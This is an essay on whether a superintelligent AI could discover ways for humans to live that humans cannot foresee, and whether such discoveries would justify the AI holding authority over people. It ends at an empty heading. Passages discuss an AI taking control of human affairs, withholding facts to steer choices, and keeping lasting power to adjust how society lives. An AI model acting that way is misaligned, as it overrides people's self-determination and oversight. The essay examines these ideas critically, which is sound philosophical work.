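# Could a superintelligent AI find better ways for humans to live that humans cannot foresee?

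## What the question asks

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to think far better than people one day. They hope such machines could find many better ways for people to live that people have missed, including some that no human would think of. A way of living here means any lasting arrangement of work, family, property, government, education or daily habit, for one person or a whole society. The weekend and the old-age pension are examples, and people lived without either for most of history. The worry is that people who lived by the machines' discoveries would no longer be running their own lives, even if the discoveries were good.

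Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prominently expressed this hope in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that most people underestimate how radical the benefits of AI could be. *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he looks back on that essay, lists the areas where AI could bring enormous advances: biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. Much of the list consists of cures and wealth, which people already want. Peace, work and meaning are closer to the present question because they concern how people live with one another and what they do all day. Amodei also doubted whether human institutions are mature enough for the power AI would give them.

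*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) presents the worry as a bargain in which people give up their autonomy and a very capable AI relieves them of the fatigue of making decisions. In this scenario, people accept voluntarily because they already trade liberty for convenience, and they end up unable to decide for themselves which goals to pursue.

*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing whether language models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a sample exchange on this question. A user asks whether it would really be bad if superintelligent AI took control of human affairs, since it would probably decide better. The reply labelled "bad" agrees, while the one labelled "good" objects that human values conflict, so often no single solution is best, and that flourishing usually involves deciding for oneself. If values conflict deeply enough, a superintelligence has fewer better ways of living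 to find. The second objection applies even if there are many to find, because imposing them would still do damage if deciding for oneself is part of a good life.

### Four claims

The hope contains at least four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

- Existence: there are ways of organising life that are better than any people now imagine.
- Discovery: a superintelligence would find them.
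- Recognition: people could tell that they are better.
- Authority: whoever finds them may put them into effect.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still fall short of skilled people in much ordinary professional work, so none is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

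Even if better ways to live exist, a superintelligent AI might not be able to find them. Whether a way of living works may depend on facts that even a superintelligence can't work out by thinking, such as how children turn out after growing up that way. The AI might then have to wait a generation while people tried it.

Even if an AI discovered a better way to live, people might not recognize it as better. David Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* examines a similar problem in the old case for rule by the wise. It divides that case into four tenets: political judgements can be true or false; a few people know the truth about them much better than the rest; their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power; and enough of the others can identify these knowers to put them in power legitimately. Estlund leaves the first two unchallenged and argues against the fourth. A car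 owner can judge a mechanic's skill by whether the car runs, because everybody agrees that a car ought to run. In politics people disagree about the goals themselves, so a record of success is much weaker evidence of wisdom. The argument requires only that reasonable people can disagree about who the wise are, not that nobody can ever identify them.

Estlund's problem is identifying a wise ruler, while the recognition claim is about seeing that an arrangement is better. People can sometimes do one without the other. For example, a visitor can see that a foreign city's trams work well without knowing who planned them.

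Even if people recognise that an arrangement is better, it does not follow that whoever proposed it has the authority to impose it. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund named this mistake and replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argued that if being right were enough to justify coercion, we could decide whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is correct, and a powerful enough church could settle that by itself. Jason Brennan, writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives the example of a sister-in-law who is a dietitian. She knows better than Brennan what Brennan should eat, but that does not entitle her to dictate the menu.

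The claims also don't have to be taken in order. Parents have an infant vaccinated before the infant can recognize the benefit, so they claim authority without recognition. People disagree about whether adults could ever be in the infant's position in relation to a machine.

### What "better" means

Flourishing means a life going well for the person who lives it. Philosophers more often call this "well-being", and they separate what is good in itself for someone from what is merely useful. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as its example of something merely useful. Theories of what is good in itself fall into three standard families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit in 1984. The families differ on what a superintelligence would have to find.

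Hedonism equates well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a new pleasure makes a life better even if nobody wanted it beforehand. On the face of it, a perfect illusion does too. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its user the convincing experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. He thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not merely seem to do them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry treats this as a weighty but not decisive objection to hedonism. A hedonist who accepts the machine would say that a superintelligence that built it had found a better way to live, but most other people would call the discovery a disaster.

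Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. These theories have trouble with benefits a person does not foresee, as an example in the same entry shows. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of life outside, so he stays. Surely he might have been better off leaving. To allow for this, some theorists consider what a person would want if fully informed. But the entry adds that the person must actually have the desire, so giving people something they would want if they knew more, but do not want now, does not benefit them.

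This narrows the existence claim considerably. A superintelligence could still find new, perhaps astonishing, means to ends that people already have, but a wholly new kind of good would be worth nothing to anyone until somebody wanted it. It is doubtful that creating the desire would help. Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which users can always satisfy because the supply is free and unlimited. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, taking up the drug would be an improvement. Some desire theorists avoid this result by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, which for most people does not include addiction. The case matters more once a machine can shape what people want, since it could then satisfy many desires without benefiting anyone.

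Objective list theories count certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, as good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. These theories leave the most room for unforeseen goods, because something could have belonged on the list all along without anyone noticing. Critics find these theories elitist. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which the items benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or desires them. This comes close to requiring endorsement, meaning that the person approves of the life they lead or are offered, either before or after living it. Another answer is to put autonomy on the list. A superintelligence that imposed an otherwise excellent life would then take away one good while supplying others, and might leave the person worse off overall.

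None of these theories settles who may decide how people live. A person can believe that one kind of life is best for everybody and that nobody may force it on anyone.

### Power over other people's lives

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. It need not involve force. The clear cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry include lying and withholding information that a person has a right to have. An AI that never forced anyone to do anything could therefore still be paternalistic if it withheld facts that might lead people to choose badly.

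Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices and that one cannot control, even if it never interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves them alone, but who is still not free. The moral arguments later in this report cover how strongly this idea counts against a benevolent superintelligence.

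Self-determination is people deciding how they live. Its personal form is a person's control over their own life. John Stuart Mill thought this valuable even when the person chooses imperfectly, holding that a way of living is best for someone "because it is his own mode". The collective form is a people deciding together on its laws and institutions. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) uses the end of colonial rule to test theories of why collective self-determination matters, since most people regard the liberation of the colonies as a moral triumph. A society can have one form without the other. A majority may freely adopt an arrangement that a minority has to live under, and an unelected ruler may leave each person's private life alone.

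Lock-in is a choice about how society is run that people cannot later undo. It makes a mistake about any of the four claims more serious, so people need stronger evidence to try an arrangement they cannot reverse than to try one they can.

### Three grades of the unforeseeable

The word "unforeseeable" covers several situations, and they put different demands on recognition.

Some improvements that nobody has thought of yet would be clear once stated. People carried suitcases by hand for generations, but anyone who sees one with wheels immediately understands the advantage. People can judge a proposal of this kind before they adopt it, wherever it came from.

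People can know other improvements only by living them. Friends can describe the broken nights and the affection of life with a first child, but the description leaves out most of what matters. By the time people can judge such an improvement for themselves, the experience may have changed them. Someone who approves of a new life after ten years may have learned that it is good, or may simply have got used to it.

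The third grade is beyond human understanding. A dog benefits from a vaccination, but no explanation could make it understand why. If people were to a superintelligence roughly what dogs are to a vet, they might see some effects of a new arrangement, such as better health, but never grasp the reasons for it, so they would have to decide on trust. It is unclear whether anything about human life belongs in this grade, and much of the disagreement about the recognition claim is over that question.

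### A worked case: kidney exchange

Kidney exchange, an invention from transplant medicine, illustrates all four claims. Some patients with failing kidneys have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. As *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* explains, two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving a compatible kidney to the other donor's patient. A programme that arranges swaps is a simple mechanism, meaning a set of rules that determines what each member of a group gets based on what the members do.

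Kidney swaps were possible long before anyone used them. According to Contemporary Clinic's *Are Transplant Chains the Answer to Our Kidney Deficit?*, surgeons in Boston carried out the first successful transplant from a living donor in 1954, between identical twins, and transplants from unrelated living donors followed about a decade later. A swap requires no other kind of operation, but Felix Rapaport did not propose the idea until 1986. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* dates the first exchange programme to 1991, in South Korea, and the first national one to 2003, in the Netherlands. The first swap in the United States took place at Rhode Island Hospital in 2000.

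The arrangement was possible for about twenty years before anyone proposed it. This is decent evidence that people overlook good arrangements, including simple ones. But a person found this one, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would find the ones people still overlook.

Recognizing that the idea was good was the easy part, because it is clear once stated and patients, donors and doctors already agreed on the goal, a working kidney. People would not start from such agreement when judging proposals for how to raise children or divide property.

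Getting the authority to carry out the swaps took longer. Rapaport was right, but donors and patients still had to consent to surgery, and doctors had to reconcile operating on a healthy donor with their duty to do no harm. Legislators also had to act, because American law forbids giving an organ in return for anything of value, and a swap resembled such a trade. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that exchanges were running only in limited areas, partly for fear of breaking this ban. The Senate passed a bill to remove the obstacle by unanimous consent, and the House passed a companion bill by 422 votes to 0. The *Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2007), which exempts paired donation from the criminal penalties, became law on 21 December 2007, more than two decades after Rapaport's proposal. In 2024, donor exchanges accounted for 23.4% of the 6,419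 living-donor kidney transplants in the United States, or about 1,500 (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

Japan still had no nationwide kidney exchange programme in 2025. Its transplantation society had considered individual swaps about two decades earlier and found no ethical problem with them, but saw no urgent need for a national scheme. In the survey behind *Potential of Kidney Exchange Programs (KEPs) in Japan*, 66.4% of transplant centres thought the country needs one. Between 2012 and 2021, Japanese doctors abandoned 251 planned living-donor transplants for immunological reasons. Some of those pairs might have found a swap through a national programme.

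## Arguments that the best human lives lie beyond present imagination

Kidney exchange was a human idea that gave patients something they already wanted. In *Transhumanist Values*, an essay from the early 2000s, Nick Bostrom defends a much bolder version of the existence claim, suggesting that no human can now picture some of the best possible lives. Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

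### The space of possible lives

Bostrom starts from human limits. People rarely live past a hundred, can think about only a few things at once, have a handful of senses and have little control over their moods. Chimpanzees are limited too, and cannot understand what it is like to have human ambitions or belong to a human society. Bostrom sees no reason to think humans are the one species whose brains can reach everything worthwhile. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are therefore probably a tiny part of what physics allows, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable.

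Bostrom calls the points in this space "modes of being", a phrase he describes in a related paper as a convenience. A reader who thinks that value lies in experiences, achievements, satisfied preferences or whole lives can substitute that instead, so the argument does not depend on one theory of well-being.

Nobody can describe these wonderful lives, but that is almost no evidence against them, and none in their favour. A chimpanzee would be unable to picture human life whether human life was good or bad, and people trying to picture lives beyond their own reach are in the same position.

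The argument doesn't show how much of the space is good. The space must also contain kinds of misery and confusion that no human can picture, so somebody would have to search it for the good parts. Most of the lives Bostrom has in mind would need a different brain, which makes the argument weaker support for better ways of organising life for people as they are. It still gives some support, because people who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and none of them could have pictured the pleasure of reading a novel.

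### Goods that nobody wants yet

Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value to explain how something people cannot imagine could still be good by their own standards. On this theory, something is a value for a person if they would want to want it if they knew fully what it would be like and were thinking as clearly as possible. Merely wanting it is not enough, because an addict may want a drug and wish they didn't.

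On this theory, life as a cook may already be a value for the orphan raised in a monastery, because he would want to want it if he knew what it was like. Similarly, a sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in water. Bostrom concludes that people could explore very different ways of living without giving up their present values, since some of what they value now may lie in lives they do not yet understand.

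Bostrom's argument requires that acquaintance with a new way of life reveal what people already value without changing it. But someone might need a larger brain to become acquainted with a life that only a larger brain can have, and by the time they approved of that life, they might no longer have the dispositions they started with. With enough alteration, a person could come to approve of almost anything. Rubin (2009), a critic of transhumanism, worries similarly that familiar aims may come to mean something nobody can now comprehend. Rubin thinks transhumanists cover over this ignorance with a belief in diversity that is consistent with human extinction.

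### Evidence from the best moments

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a fictional letter from a happy future being to a human of today. It hardly describes daily life in utopia. The future being asks the reader to remember the best moments of their life and treat them as proof that a higher kind of life is possible. Such moments fade quickly and are hard to recall accurately, so people may underestimate how good life has already been at its best.

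Reports of extreme experiences suggest that the best human moments are far better than an ordinary good day. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky described seconds of bliss during his epilepsy for which one could give up ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People have no agreed unit for such ratings, so the exact ratio means little. Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and quite different minds might have much better experiences than either man described.

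Even so, people might not be able to live at that level all the time, and a life of bliss might not be a good one. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a related problem by imagining a world where technology has solved every practical problem and machines do every useful task better than people. Work would lose its point, and so might much of what people do in their free time. People who exercise to stay fit wouldn't need to if a pill worked as well, and even parents might find that machines were better at bringing up their children.

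Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that they can reach only by their own efforts, as a golfer does. Traditions and ties to other people could also give them reasons to do some things in person. Bostrom also expects that people who adjusted to such a world would notice values that they are now too numb to sense. This repeats the existence claim and adds that nobody has noticed these goods because hunger, illness and work take up most of people's attention. It is a belief that nobody has lived in such a world to check.

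### How a wonderful future could fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, reach a similar conclusion without relying on unimaginable experiences. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything they like as long as they harm nobody. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this society could still miss most of the value humanity could achieve, even though many people would think it was about as good as things could get.

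They argue partly from history. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid ranks. Often the wrong was not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A future society could have an equally serious flaw that goes unnoticed. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Or it might adopt the wrong theory of well-being and fill the world with blissful beings who have no autonomy, or with accomplished people who feel much less joy than they could.

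One such flaw could be very costly if the value of a future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored as a share of its best possible level. The scores are multiplied together, so small shortfalls build up:

| Score on each of ten factors | Share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
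| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |

If the factors are multiplied, a society that scored 80% on each would have about a ninth of the best possible value. If they were averaged, it would have 80%. Multiplication also means that one very low score can remove most of a future's value. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

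Forethought also calculates how futures score if five factors take random values between 0 and 1. The average score is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. A future can therefore be better than most and still have only about 7% of the value of an exceptionally good one.

This argument depends on multiplying the scores for different factors. Multiplying is plausible for some combinations, such as happiness and freedom, since a life with only one of them seems badly lacking. It is less plausible that a society with no great music would be worthless however well it did otherwise. The result also depends on the number of factors, because splitting "happiness" into three factors lowers the total for the same society. And because its scores never fall below zero, the model cannot represent futures that are worse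 than nothing.

The product model also gives some support to improvements that people can already imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life is going well in every respect except chronic pain or severe depression. That person's well-being may be much closer to the median than to that of today's best lives. Curing the condition would then be an enormous gain, which people can recognize without discovering a new kind of good.

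### Which theories of value escape the argument

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, has a value of 1. Common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They add that a person can rank the gamble higher without thinking anyone should take it.

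They call a theory "fussy" if very few futures come close to the best by its standard, and "easygoing" if many do. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is fussy. It counts twice as many equally good lives as twice as valuable, so a future's value depends heavily on how many galaxies people settle. About 20 billion are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

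Putting a ceiling on value, so that after a certain point more good things add very little, avoids this conclusion only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe does not work, because the universe is so large, and may contain so many other civilisations, that humanity's contribution would hardly bring the total closer to the ceiling. Within that small range, doubling the contribution would still roughly double its value.

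Even then, the ranking of societies can depend on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose that each unit of good closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1, and that bad things count in the same way towards a floor of −1. One society produces ten units of good and one of bad, and another produces five units of good and nothing bad. If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the first society has nine units left and scores 0.998, while the second scores 0.969. If it applies the limits to good and bad separately, the first society gets 0.999 for the good and loses 0.5 for the bad, so its score falls to 0.499, well below the second's 0.969.

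Counting good and bad things separately makes the theory sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose a common-sense utopia around a single star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on value. One star's worth of bad things then gets halfway to the floor, which subtracts half of all the value available. Forethought calculates that a civilisation spread across the reachable universe would fall short of a mostly great future if it used as little as one part in 10²² of its resources for bad ends.

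Subtracting first gives an easygoing theory. But if the value of a million galaxies of good lives exactly cancelled that of a million galaxies of terrible ones, the theory implies that adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes the theory implausible. The result is strange, but so is the idea that a single bad solar system could halve the value of an otherwise perfect universe.

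Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument also does not apply to theories on which some futures cannot be compared. They assume that any two futures can be ranked, which Forethought's notes describe as a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks a contemplative society and an adventurous one are good in different ways, with neither better overall, may not accept that there is a single best future to fall short of.

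In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person is unsure which of three theories is right and gives each equal credence. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and almost nothing on the third, which has no ceiling on value. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. Averaging this way assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the third theory more weight, and common-sense utopia does worse under those.

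Most of this argument concerns the value of the whole future, not how well each person's life goes. Everyone in common-sense utopia might live about as well as a human can, even if the future scored very low because most galaxies were empty. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse, one of the series' authors also warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren, since today's world without its harm and pain might reach only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future. The parts of the argument that bear on human flourishing are the unnoticed flaws, the rival theories of well-being and the reports of extreme experiences. These make it likely that better lives are possible, but do not show how much better they would be. *Viatopia*, an essay by MacAskill that Forethought published in January 2026, is about aiming for a society that can steer itself towards a very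 good future without first deciding which one.

### Expecting a better player to win

The discovery claim needs a separate argument, and people cannot make it by listing what a superintelligence would discover. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's later remark that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could.

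Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that people can sometimes predict what a cleverer mind will achieve even when they cannot predict its actions. He considers a game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for both of them, but can still confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know which way the car will turn at any junction, but knows it will end up at the airport.

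Arbital makes the point more precise with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the observer should conclude that the move has an advantage the observer missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

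Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. Arbital notes an exception for very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best play and a superintelligence has no better moves to find. Deciding how to live is much more complex, so a superintelligence could probably find ways to live that humans would not foresee.

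This supports the discovery claim only if the machine is trying to find lives that are good for people. Kasparov's victory is predictable because everybody knows what counts as winning, but people have no such agreement about how to live. A surprising proposal from a superintelligence would be encouraging only if the superintelligence shared people's aims, and would otherwise be alarming.

Chess also has no hidden information and no luck, unlike human life. AI Impacts, a research project, uses pinball to show that some things are unpredictable for any mind. Each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a disk. If uncertainty about the effects of a new kind of family or government grew this way, more intelligence would not be enough to foresee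 them.

A driver does not need to foresee everything, though, and can take another road if one is closed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared this to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C without anyone predicting when the heating will come on. A superintelligence might achieve good results for a whole society in the same way, by watching what happens and making corrections. But it would then need lasting power to observe and adjust how people live, which is much more to ask than permission to make one proposal.

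### Better and stranger

Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) also argues that a much better world would probably make a visitor from today uncomfortable. It imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People who grew up in the present don't notice how strange it is. Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, likewise thinks the best future would look alien to people now.

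In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that utopias and dystopias both tend to confirm what their writers already believed. A libertarian, for example, imagines a utopia with free markets or a dystopia with regulators. He therefore asks writers to also imagine a "weirdtopia", a world that offends their sensibilities but is arguably better than their utopia.

The worked example is about science. In the utopia, everyone reads good popular science books and great scientists are as famous as rock stars. In the dystopia, the public finds science boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, science is secret. People pass through frightening initiations and make discoveries for themselves, because being told the answer would spoil the discovery, as being told the ending would spoil a film. Everyone can experience making a revolutionary discovery, even if thousands of others have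 already made it. Yudkowsky left the economic, sexual, governmental, technological and cognitive weirdtopias for readers to fill in.

The exercise shows that people can think of an appealing arrangement by deliberately going against their own taste, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement would work. Keeping science secret, for example, would presumably delay cures. Yudkowsky denies that an idea is right because it is shocking, and points out that the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse. While writing fiction set in such a world, he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks really would be good. He may have discovered something, but people also come to like ideas they have spent a long time on, and it is hard to tell which has happened in one's own case.

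The Franklin example is also open to challenge. In the LessWrong discussion *Utopian hope versus reality*, a commenter imagines someone from the past who is impressed by modern health, travel and peace but approves of none of the changes in culture or norms. He sees a rich world in which his own values are almost extinct. Dismissing his reaction as discomfort at something better assumes that present values are the right standard. A person of today who recoiled from a superintelligence's utopia could make the same complaint.

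### The case for more familiar lives

Writers have imagined ideal societies for centuries, with little success in making them attractive. In his essay *Serious Stories*, quoted in *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, Yudkowsky calls every utopia ever constructed a place where "you wouldn't actually want to live".

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes trying to test this. He collected the most appealing utopias he could find, added some of his own and surveyed several hundred people about them. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. One built around government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left. The highest-rated was a rich society where people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. It specified almost nothing about how people would spend their days, which left respondents free to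 imagine keeping whatever they liked about their present lives.

People may already have found the main ingredients of a good life. If love, friendship, health and absorbing work are near the top of what a human can enjoy, the best possible lives will resemble the happiest lives today. Better ways of organising society could still give many more people such lives, but those lives would not be beyond present imagination.

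Karnofsky instead blames the way utopias are described for their lack of appeal. Stories without conflict sound dull. A single picture of daily life suits only a few people, so it sounds oppressive when applied to everyone. And any world many steps away from the present lacks things that people value but would not think to list. *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community, offers a four-hour working day and plenty of time for art and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, yet Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky responds with a range of utopias. At one end is today's world with a few definite improvements, which is easy to like but not inspiring. At the other is a world that is not designed to resemble the present, and seems both more perfect and more frightening.

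Karnofsky's explanation is plausible, and a low score for a one-paragraph description is poor evidence about what living there would be like. But his explanation also makes it harder to test the claim that better ways of living exist, because approval of a proposed utopia counts in its favour, while dislike may be due to the description. Bostrom has doubted that anyone could now draw up a detailed blueprint for utopia. He compares the attempt to great apes deciding whether to become human and listing "a lot of bananas" among the advantages.

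A deeper objection is that people can only judge one life better than another by their own standards. An alien way of life that is better by those standards must offer more of something people already care about, which makes it less alien than it seemed. If it is better only by some other standard, people have no obvious reason to want it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that humans set the standard for a good life, but argues that the best lives by that standard can be far beyond present ones. On their best days, people find that joy, love or understanding can go much further than they had realised, and Carlsmith thinks there is much further still to go in the same direction. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and small changes in its chemistry already produce enormous differences in experience, so it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit of how good experience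 can be. In his view, someone who fully understood and lived the best future would see in it the same thing that had moved them in their best moments, however strange it looked from outside.

This is a good answer to the objection about standards, but it has the same weakness as Bostrom's use of Lewis. A person may have to change a great deal to fully understand such a life, and whether people could judge it beforehand is a separate question. Carlsmith also concedes that familiar pictures of utopia are more likely to be right if minds and bodies stay as they are. He thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that humans can't value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. In that case, a superintelligence could find countless new forms of experience without finding a better life for anyone.

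## Whether people could recognise an unfamiliar way of life as better

Carlsmith's answer appeals to someone who has fully understood and lived the best future. People deciding whether to adopt a new way of life have not lived it, so they have to rely on descriptions, other people's reports or a machine's forecast. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the largest changes in life, these sources leave out what people most need to know.

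### Experiences that change the person judging them

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple deciding whether to have their first child. As guides for prospective parents recommend, they imagine life with a child, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever seems better. Paul thinks this way of choosing is not rational, whatever they decide.

The argument starts from ordinary decision theory. A person lists the possible outcomes of an act, estimates how likely and how good each one is, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

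EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

The rational choice is the act with the highest expected value, and rough estimates are enough to identify it. But the couple care mainly about what parenthood would be like for them, and Paul argues that they cannot estimate the value of that experience even roughly.

Paul explains why with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics and biology of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it. Until then she cannot tell whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks childless people are in the same position, because babysitting teaches them how to hold a bottle but not what it is like to raise a child of their own.

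Rules for choosing under uncertainty don't help, because they also require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be. A cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad, but only because they have eaten steak and bad seafood before. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad "disgusting" would be, so they can't apply the same rule.

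Having a child often changes what the parents care about. When it does, even a couple who could foresee everything would have to decide whether to judge parenthood by their present values or by the ones they would have afterwards. Suppose a childless life would leave someone's values unchanged and scores 6 out of 10 by them, while parenthood scores 3 by their present values but 9 by the values they would have as a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry describes a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to combine the scores of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If only the present and future selves count, parenthood wins when the present self gets less than half the weight and loses when it gets more, but the scores don't determine what the weights should be. The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that Pettigrew's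 proposal treats a future self like another person with a vote, and that a 9 from one self may not mean the same as a 9 from another.

A new kind of family, or a society without paid work, could change people at least as much as a first child does.

### What people can learn from others

Many philosophers think Paul underestimates how much people can know beforehand. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice, and most people already know what it is like to be short of sleep or money. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people can often estimate how much they would like a new experience from its resemblance to familiar ones. They also imagine a mystery box that gives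 everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe, and conclude that it is rational to look.

Paul replies that someone who looks because others enjoyed looking is not choosing on the basis of what it would be like for themselves. That is true, but it matters little for whether people could recognise a better way of life. If everyone who had tried a new kind of household reported that it was better, a stranger would have a good reason to try it, even if they could not picture it well. A much bigger problem is that nobody has lived under an arrangement a machine has just devised, so the first people to try it would have to rely on the machine's forecast.

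Later groups could use data on how earlier ones fared. Paul considers this approach for parenthood and finds the evidence mixed. Many studies found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average, while one found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul also thinks it would be bizarre for someone who had always wanted a child to drop the idea because of an average. This may be less bizarre than Paul thinks, since people routinely give up appealing plans after hearing how they turned out for others.

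A better reason for caution is that the average person's experience may not be a guide to one's own. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one does not know that their own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%. The first people to try a new way of life would probably be volunteers who already liked the idea, so their reports might not apply to other people.

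Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformation for the sake of discovery, by asking whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they will become, even though they can't know how it will go. But curiosity does not help anyone choose between two new lives, and it seems a poor reason for having a child, whose interests count too. It is a worse reason for remaking a society, because a legislature would be taking the risk for everyone, including people who were not curious, whereas a volunteer who joins an experimental community out of curiosity takes most of the risk personally.

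Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended taking smaller steps that people can reverse, as when a couple live together before marrying. This is sensible, but small steps can lead to a life that a person would have refused at the start. A superintelligence could take people a long way in small steps, with their approval at each one. What produced that approval would determine whether they had learned something or merely drifted.

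### Humans who serve ants

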